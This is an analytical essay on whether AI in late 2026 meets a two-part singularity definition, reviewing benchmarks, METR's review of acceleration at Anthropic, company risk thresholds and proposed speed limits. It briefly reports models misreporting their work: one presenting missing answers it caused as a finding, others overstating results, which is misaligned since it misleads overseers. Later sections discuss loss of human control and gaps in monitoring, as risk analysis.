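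The theorem prover is a better example of sustained self-improvement than a chess program, which could not improve further once it played optimally, because there is always a harder theorem to prove. The example assumes that the prover never gets stuck. It also shows how a machine can keep improving itself without becoming general, because the prover's proofs give its successors practice at mathematics but not at conversation.

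The word "and" in the definition excludes the emulation and the theorem prover. How much else it excludes depends on how closely the two conditions are linked. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some machine will meet the general-capability condition by a certain date. If such a machine would have a 95% chance of being able to sustain its own improvement, the chance of both is

0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 48%,

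so the second condition hardly matters. If the machine would have only a 40% chance, the chance of both falls to 20%. The first case is more plausible on the humanity reading and the second on the typical-adult reading, so people who disagree about whether the second condition is redundant may just have different humans in mind.

If self-improvement comes first, requiring both conditions mainly affects the date of the ultimate singularity. Suppose an ASARA can sustain its own improvement from 2030, and its successors can do everything humans can do by 2034. Under the two-part definition, the ultimate singularity arrives in 2034, four years after the process that produced it began.

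## How far narrow automation and present-day AI meet the two conditions

A welding robot on a car assembly line repeats a path that engineers have programmed, more precisely and for longer than any person could. It fails the general-capability condition because it can only weld. It also fails the self-sustaining-improvement condition, because its welding doesn't improve until an engineer writes a better program. Using such robots to assemble more robots would only give the factory more machines of the same design, and people would still design the next model.

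A chess engine comes closer to improving itself. Sunehag notes that besides searching through moves, an engine may use trained numbers, a book of opening moves, and endgame tables, which contain results for positions with few pieces left. A computer can work out an endgame table without advice from chess players, and an engine that consults it plays better. But building a table is a different task from consulting one, and playing games is an inefficient way to build one. Writing a better program for building tables is a third task, which the engine can't do at all. Engines that train on their own games, like AlphaZero, improve themselves for a while, but they level off and can still only play games.

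Collecting narrow systems doesn't produce a general one either. Suppose a company has 10,000 programs, each for a different task, and a dispatcher that sends every job to the right one. The collection might cover most of the work people do this year. But when a new task comes up, somebody has to build another program, whereas a new employee would only need to be shown what to do. If the collection could build the missing program itself, it would no longer be narrow.

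A single general model in late 2026 can draft a contract, write software and plan a holiday. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's newest public model "almost" AGI. Mollick's standard for AGI is being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as Mollick says, most actual jobs. Even by that standard, the model falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

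### Mathematics beyond the human level

FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as Latent Space reported at the model's launch. It also solved the only problem in the tier that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models' scores on it are now too close to tell which is better.

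Most benchmark problems have known answers, but the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had no known proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge had guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

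Mathematicians had failed to find a proof for 167 years, so in this part of mathematics AI has already done more than the general-capability condition requires. Alpöge's part matters to whether Claude could have found the proof alone, but judging by past attempts, a mathematician without AI would not have found it either.

Another proof shows what large groups of agents can do. Sunehag cites OpenAI's report from September that about 10,000 agents had worked on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 88 hours they exchanged 2.7 million messages and proved that a fluid pushed by a smooth force can develop a singularity in finite time (in the mathematician's sense of the word). If all the agents worked throughout, they put in

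10,000 × 88 = 880,000 hours,

which is about 440 years of work for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. A large human institute could supply that much labour, though not in four days. This is some evidence for the reading that compares the machine with humanity working together.

This evidence comes from an unusually favourable field, however, because a computer can reject failed proofs, and most jobs have no such automatic check.

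### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch's staff tested whether AI could do their own jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, from October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

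The graders scored the work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's, so a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on another six models, including two newer ones. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six met the staff standard on any task.

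An average of 82% and no completed tasks may seem hard to reconcile. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each of them 82% of the time. If the failures are independent, it meets all 20 in only

0.82²⁰ ≈ 2%

of its attempts. At 97% per requirement, it would complete the task about 54% of the time. Real failures aren't independent, and some requirements are harder than others, but the calculation shows why completed tasks can stay near zero for a long time and then increase quickly. One task has already gone this way. Hong and colleagues removed the making of basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

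The failures are mostly due to poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer made a simple one. In November Hong found that models doing research reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Models did better at clearly defined jobs, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

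The test is strict in that the models had to get everything right without feedback, while human employees get comments on their first drafts. It also compares the models with specialists. Most adults couldn't design a good experiment on language models, so a machine could fail every task at Epoch and still match a typical adult. The results are evidence that AI falls short of the best person in each field, but much weaker evidence that it falls short of a typical adult.

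### Freelancers, card players and copying an article

Other tests that compare AI with skilled people give similar results. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Its work still fell short of the professional's on about five projects in six.

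Slay the Spire is a strategy video game in which players build a deck of cards, and Epoch uses it to test long unaided play. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at the basic difficulty. Mantell and Stewart report that at the hardest setting it wins 17% and the best model wins 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Because the game is almost ten years old, the models could have read a great deal about it, so the researchers also tested them on the 2026 sequel. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, while top players win about 95%. So Astra can play a fairly new game well, but not as well as the best people.

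Strength in one field is also a poor guide to strength in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra set a record in mathematics when it came out but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra's successor first overall on 206 professional tasks but found it weak at software engineering.

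For the typical-adult reading, the most telling failures are on tasks that need no expertise. In February, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) described an attempt to have agents move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a tedious job that takes a person about two hours. Claude couldn't copy the whole text at once and began reading it screenshot by screenshot. ChatGPT's agent copied the main text but left out some footnotes and made up the others. The article also mentions a finding that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on METR's main tasks.

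Those agents are now old. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. An office worker who failed more than a quarter of ordinary computer tasks would be doing the job badly, though it isn't clear that a typical adult would score much higher on this test.

### Physical work and learning on the job

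All of these tests take place on a computer. Today's AI is furthest from the general-capability condition in physical work, and Todd's example of something AI still can't do, making a sandwich, is a physical task. Narrow and general systems have complementary faults here. The welding robot is strong and exact but needs the car to be in precisely the right position, while a language model can explain how to clean almost any kitchen but can't physically clean one. Developers are training related models to control robots. Videos of the results can be impressive, but each shows only that a robot did something once, perhaps in a prepared room, and the condition requires it to cope with an unfamiliar kitchen about as reliably as an adult would.

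Lasting learning is harder to judge because few tests measure it. Each model in Epoch's study had one attempt at each task, so the study doesn't show whether a model would improve over several months, as most new employees would. The February attempt provides a little evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article for Epoch's newsletter, then received about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. It fixed some problems but introduced others, and the researcher decided that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier.

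An agent can keep notes, tests and intermediate results in files and use them in later tasks. Sunehag points out that finding and using these files also takes work, which limits an agent that can read only so much at once. Notes work well for facts, such as which colleague approves a budget, but probably less well for taste. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics to work from and still couldn't design one in the same style. The gap has probably narrowed since GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, because agents can now use notes in place of some long-term memory, but it has not closed.

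### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The best public evidence on self-improvement comes from METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

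METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges overall that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

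AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's own claim covers only well-specified tasks. Models do best on such tasks, as Epoch also found in its study of office work, so a doubling on the index needn't mean that their research judgement is improving twice as fast.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times, which is another reason for caution. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

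Outsiders can't check much of this and have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR was itself unsure, and acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

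Some readers explained the published graph differently. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suspects that part of the change was a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger type of model. METR had argued that a jump alone could not explain the change. dprkay combines a jump with later growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which also fits the points well. Progress would still have sped up, but by less.

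### Time horizons of up to 27 hours

METR also measures models' time horizons. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the method:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, and METR records how long each one takes them.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

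A simple curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^k),

where t is the length of the task, T is the time horizon, and k says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = T, the chance is one half.

The model behind the original ChatGPT had a horizon of about 30 seconds, according to Understanding AI, and GPT-4 had one of 4 minutes. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from 20 November 2026, gives about an hour for March 2025 and up to 27 hours for the best public models now, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in under two years, because

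log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2 doublings, and 6.2 × 3.6 ≈ 22 months.

On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

The tasks are mostly software, and a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length, so it can't necessarily be left alone for 27 hours of any work. The figures for GPT-6 Astra given earlier, 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, imply that k is about 0.6. On the same curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.6 hours. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of under a minute, though this estimate extends the curve too far beyond the data to be reliable.

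### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80%, and considers this substantially uncertain. That is a share of the acceleration and not of the progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and AI's part of it is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Without AI's help, the pace would be about 1.18 instead of 1.9, so that help accounts for about 38% of current progress (0.72/1.9).

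Even the 80% may be too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and that the chips then deserve part of the credit. The essay uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

To double the pace through labour alone, a laboratory needs about 3.5 times as much labour, since 2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5. If it also doubles its research compute, it needs only twice the labour. Labour then accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, and AI's share is smaller if newly hired people supply some of that labour. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half. The self-sustaining-improvement condition allows a machine to buy its chips, so relying on extra compute doesn't rule out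 meeting the condition. But it does make the speed-up weaker evidence of what AI could do with fixed hardware.

Counting code would exaggerate AI's contribution even more. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled why a laboratory's code output can grow much more than its research output. When code takes less effort to write, engineers write more of it for each useful result. They can try ideas they would previously have dismissed, many of which will turn out to be bad.

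### AI as a researcher

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which neither model had seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

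*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had done the original work judged the results and rejected both.

Both studies are small, and the models in the second are several months older than today's best. But their findings match those of Epoch's study of office work, in which the later models still reused ideas and settled for first attempts. According to Latent Space, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described GPT-6 Astra as the automated AI research intern he had wanted. The comparison fits the evidence quite well, because an intern can do a lot of useful work but somebody else chooses the project and checks the result.

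Models that are poor at inventing methods could still help to double a laboratory's pace, because by Amdahl's law AI only has to do half of the work instantly to achieve that. The improvement would still stop if the people stopped working. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do at least 90% of the work, which would probably include much of what the two studies found it does badly.

So a faster pace doesn't show that AI can improve without people or that the improvement will last. Part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding successful attempts, which made progress easier for a while no matter who was doing the research. Sunehag describes a common pattern in which a new method starts slowly, then supports rapid progress, and finally yields smaller gains as people use up its opportunities. During the rapid phase, this pattern looks the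 same as the start of improvement that never levels off.

Progress can also speed up while each improvement takes more work, provided that the total work done grows faster than the work each improvement takes. Sunehag cites GitHub's report that developers and coding agents made 7.38 billion commits, or saved changes to code, in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. An industry that adds resources at that rate can accelerate for years even if its machines become no more efficient at producing improvements.

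### Whether the acceleration will continue

The evidence for continued acceleration is stronger than it was a year ago. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), one of METR's central conclusions is that there are no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Ajeya Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

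Whether it will compound is the point in dispute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers might draw. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence for this. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating up to superintelligence, for which the report is only moderate evidence. Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three stages:

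1. More capable AI supplies more research labour. The report suggests that this stage is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
2. More labour adds to total research effort, unless a shortage of compute for experiments prevents it. Extra labour seems to have doubled the pace without hitting this limit, which rules out the strongest bottleneck views. A shortage could still appear later.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI. This stage looks somewhat stronger than before, since the same inputs led to more progress than expected.

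The second point conflicts with Tadepalli's argument. If Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute, the past year doesn't show what extra labour can do without extra compute, and the strong bottleneck views could still be right. A laboratory could settle this by holding its research compute fixed for six months while it kept upgrading its AI researchers, but none has an obvious commercial reason to try.

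### A verdict on each reading

For the general-capability condition, the six readings come out as follows in December 2026:

| Compared with | Cognitive tasks only | Cognitive and physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | Nearly met. AI does better than a typical adult at most desk tasks, but lasting learning and reliable computer use are probably still exceptions. | Not met. Ordinary housework is enough to fail it. |
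| The best person in each field | Not met. AI is ahead in parts of mathematics and behind in research design, graphic design and some games. | Not met. |
| Humanity working together | Not met, although AI has solved some problems that humanity had not. | Not met. |

The top-left verdict is the most debatable. Someone who allows a few exceptions and lets the system keep notes could reasonably say that the best models already pass. But they fail if "anything" is taken literally, because one counterexample is enough and there are still several.

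The readings of the self-sustaining-improvement condition differ over what counts as the machine, how the improvement has to grow and what people may supply:

| Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A laboratory, including its staff, keeps improving its models | Met so far, as it was before AI could write code |
| AI helps to produce its successors | Met |
| AI does all the research, and people supply only things like chips, electricity and permission | Not met. People still choose the questions and catch the bad results |
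| AI also makes its own chips or runs its own industry | Not met |
| Improvement doesn't level off | No sign of levelling off, but a few years of data can't establish it |
| Improvement doesn't slow down | It hasn't recently, at least on well-specified tasks |
| Improvement speeds up | Probably true at Anthropic over the past year. Nobody knows for how long |

The condition combines the third and fifth rows of this table, and today's AI fails on the third. Its results on growth look better than its results on independence, but laboratories with many human staff produce that growth.

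Present-day AI fails the two conditions partly for the same reason. Models lacked judgement when they designed experiments at Epoch, and an AI laboratory would need that same judgement from its models if its researchers left. A model that acquired it would close one of the largest gaps in the cognitive readings and remove the main known obstacle to research without people, perhaps within the same few months. It would still be unable to do physical tasks such as making a sandwich.

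## Using the definition to judge catastrophic risk

People must be able to recognise when AI crosses a threshold for catastrophic risk, the crossing must come before the danger, and it must call for a decision. Similarly, a town beside a river may paint a line on a bridge and agree to close its floodgates when the river reaches it. The line is useful only if people can see when the water reaches it, if it is well below the top of the banks, and if everyone knows that reaching it means closing the gates.

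The threshold also has to leave enough time to notice and act. Suppose AI crosses one 12 months before it becomes dangerous. If it takes 8 months to confirm the crossing and another 6 to build safeguards, the safeguards arrive

8 + 6 − 12 = 2 months

too late.

It is hard to tell when a machine has met the two-part definition. People would have to agree on a list of tasks, test the machine on them, and then watch it improve for long enough to rule out a plateau. Watching ten generations of six months each would take five years. Meanwhile, people could easily assume that AI isn't dangerous yet because the ultimate singularity hasn't arrived.

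The definition doesn't imply any particular decision. A government could impose a rule once a machine meets it, such as a ban on letting the machine work on its successors without permission. But the government would want that ban in force earlier, because a laboratory whose machines already did all the research might no longer have the staff to take over the work again.

### Dangers that need neither condition

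The definition's worst fault is that it comes too late for some of the most serious dangers. Besides AGI and Recursive AI, Hendrycks and colleagues define two types of AI by the harm they could do:

- **Pandemic AI** can engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI** can design and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure, such as energy grids and financial systems.

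Like Recursive AI, both could arrive before AGI. Neither needs to be good at anything unrelated to its attack. They also don't have to improve themselves, so a model whose weights never change could still be Cyberwarfare AI.

An AI that falls short of these definitions can still be dangerous, because the people who misuse it can supply the abilities it lacks. Suppose an attack requires ten skills and a group has nine of them. An AI with only the tenth skill would be far from general, but it would give the group the last skill it needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also notes that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy.

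Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons that AI can cross while people still do part of the work. AI crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists.

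The UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Those models met neither condition of the definition. Attacking a real power grid would be harder, but it would make no sense to put off defending the grid until a model can also do everything else humans can.

### Lasting loss of human control

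Defenders of the definition can reply that it concerns a different danger. A pandemic or cyberattack could kill huge numbers of people but leave survivors able to rebuild and change how they use AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates such disasters from permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it. People might remain alive and even prosperous after losing that influence.

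Both conditions affect whether a loss of human control would last. People have some power over today's AI because it depends on their research and repairs. A machine that could do anything humans can, including physical work, wouldn't need people for any job. If it could also sustain its own improvement, people who had lost control would find it harder to regain it with each new generation of the machine. This is the best argument for requiring both conditions, but it is much weaker if general capability covers only cognitive tasks, because the machine would still need people to make its chips.

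Even so, the two conditions are neither sufficient nor necessary for people to lose control. A machine could meet both while people kept it in a secure building with no means of acting outside. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists access, persistence and weak safeguards, as well as capability, among the conditions for an autonomous AI to cause an existential catastrophe. People could also gradually hand over so many decisions to fairly limited systems that no institution knew how to take them back. The paper says that control can be inadequate even if AI does not surpass people in every cognitive domain.

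The paper describes the problem as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI can do that has serious consequences, and C_control is people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. This is shorthand rather than a measurement, because neither quantity has an agreed scale. A growing gap needn't be dangerous if the safeguards started with a wide margin. But the formula does show why the speed of improvement matters. If a new safeguard takes a year to develop and a new generation of AI arrives every four months, each safeguard is three generations old when it is ready.

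Self-improvement can make other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic gives this as a reason for watching AI research, since automating it could make all the other threats in its policy "develop very quickly". Of the definition's two conditions, self-sustaining improvement would be the better single warning. A weaker version of it would be better still, because it could give the warning before people became unnecessary.

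### The thresholds that companies use

The leading AI companies use weaker thresholds of this kind. Anthropic's current threshold dates from July 2026, OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's are in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. None of these thresholds requires AI to be good at anything except AI research.

| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What it triggers |
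|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could "fully substitute" for all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests, and published risk reports with outside review |
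| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is capable of "fully automated AI R&D" | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Using the model has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Stronger security against theft of the model |
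| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Stronger security still |

OpenAI's two signs of full automation are a superhuman research agent and a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second sign is a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic looks for a twofold one. By Amdahl's law, AI must take over at least 80% of the work for a fivefold speed-up and at least half for a twofold one. Anthropic's threshold should therefore give an earlier warning, though it uses a different baseline.

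Anthropic also explains what it means by doubling. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the combined improvement is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which gives

9 × 9 = 81 times,

and not 18. The baseline is the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. An earlier version of the policy left room for confusion between doubling progress and doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress. The difference matters because twice as much research labour needn't produce twice as much progress.

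These thresholds are narrower than the two-part definition, but they aren't easy to apply. In February, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". The current threshold has the same problem, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. If so, the threshold came before the danger, as it should, but Anthropic didn't recognise that its models had crossed it.

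The thresholds also call for very different decisions. OpenAI's Critical level is meant to stop development, while Anthropic's threshold triggers precautions and reporting. Anthropic had already begun some of those precautions, launching its ambitious security projects by April, seven months before it announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic's policy also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer at this threshold must argue convincingly that even state-backed attackers and its own chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

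### A threshold met by forecast

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met its threshold for automated research (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. An earlier version had said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

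The day before, the company had reported in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the safety document is about one model, while the prospectus is a prediction about the company's research as a whole. Anyone applying the two-part definition has to make the same distinction, because a single model may be unable to sustain its own improvement while the series of models it belongs to may be about to do so.

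A good reason to count expected progress is that a forecast gives people time to prepare. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up included values below and above double, so even outsiders with unusual access couldn't tell whether the company had reached the threshold's pace. A company that waited for certainty might need another year of data, and by then the pace could be far above double.

But forecasts are harder to check than measurements, which outsiders can repeat if they have the data. A forecast depends on the company's judgement and on plans it has reasons to keep secret. The company could also announce a crossing early to impress investors or late to avoid new duties. Even an honest forecast may be impossible to check afterwards. If Anthropic slows down because it expects a doubling and then never observes one, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the slowdown prevented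 it.

This problem is unavoidable for the self-sustaining-improvement condition. The condition is about whether improvement will continue, so using it as a warning requires a forecast. Anthropic's wording at least makes clear that a forecast is enough. A version of the two-part definition for risk work should make that clear too, and should require forecasters to publish a date and a probability.

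### Whether there is a point to mark

Using any of these thresholds means assuming that crossing some level of AI capability matters a great deal. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of social change will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, a machine could meet both conditions and most hospitals, courts and schools would work the same way the next day, so there might be no sharp point for a definition to mark.

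Their example is medicine. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly often overlook clinical trials, which take years. Suppose AI cuts drug discovery from four years to one month, but trials still take eight years. The total falls from 12 years to just over 8, however capable the AI is. Kapoor and colleagues then ask whether testing itself could become faster, which depends on regulators and doctors as well as on AI.

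Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already set out the background to this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI with the internet and with electricity, which changed the world, though not on any day that can be named. They count both as "normal" technologies too, despite their enormous effects.

Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad range of defences, and they consider the most neglected to be resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Better monitoring for new diseases, for example, is useful whether a disease came from a laboratory or an animal, and whether or not AI has crossed any threshold. This is an advantage over plans that depend on recognising the right moment to act.

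They still want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, even though they don't expect society to change all at once when it arrives. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning. They think most existing evaluations use tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones.

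The institutional argument works well for medicine but less well for an AI laboratory. A drug company has to recruit patients and convince a regulator before it can sell a drug. A company that wants its newest model to help design the next one already owns the model and controls the computers, and it may not need anyone else's permission. The research loop could therefore speed up while the rest of society changed slowly. Slow institutions would then be a reason for concern, because overseers would have less time to examine each new model.

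### Limits on the improvement loop

Dario Amodei draws roughly that conclusion. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes people can build it safely.

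Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself and may increase this later. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

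A required wait sets a minimum time for each generation. If every new model has to wait 14 days before it can work on its successor, there can be at most 26 generations a year, however fast the machines work. With a 90-day wait, the limit is about four. Growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, so either rule would prevent that kind of runaway growth.

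At today's pace, however, the shorter wait has little effect. If a generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds at most 8% to that time, and a 90-day wait adds at most about 50%. The real delays would be smaller, because the previous model can keep working during the wait. The rule also doesn't limit how much better each generation can be, and four very large improvements a year could be more dangerous than 26 small ones.

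According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the gap between the American laboratories is seldom more than a few months, and their lead over China seldom more than six to twelve. A company that waited 90 days on its own could lose its whole lead over its nearest rival. That is an argument for requiring the wait by law, although a national law wouldn't bind laboratories in other countries.

Sam Altman proposed limiting how intelligent AI becomes as well as how fast it advances. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his statement of 30 November, which called for limits on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". The limits could rise as people became more confident in safety measures and more capable themselves. A week later, Sanders reports, Altman said governments would need to set such a limit so that people could still understand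 AI and make good predictions about the future. He warned that things people can't understand may also be harder to control.

Altman's proposal relates more directly to control than a waiting period does, but it is harder to enforce. A regulator can easily count days, but to apply Altman's limit it would have to measure how intelligent a machine is relative to people, and nobody has settled which people or tasks to use. Amodei's proposal has a milder version of the same problem, because somebody has to decide which new models are "significantly more capable".

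Both proposals would apply before a machine met the two-part definition, and Amodei's reasoning depends on this. According to The Straits Times, he said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but that they could gain this ability "in the near future". A speed limit is much easier to impose while the self-improvement loop still needs people. It is also compatible with much of what Kapoor and colleagues want, since the value of a waiting period depends on what institutions do with the time.

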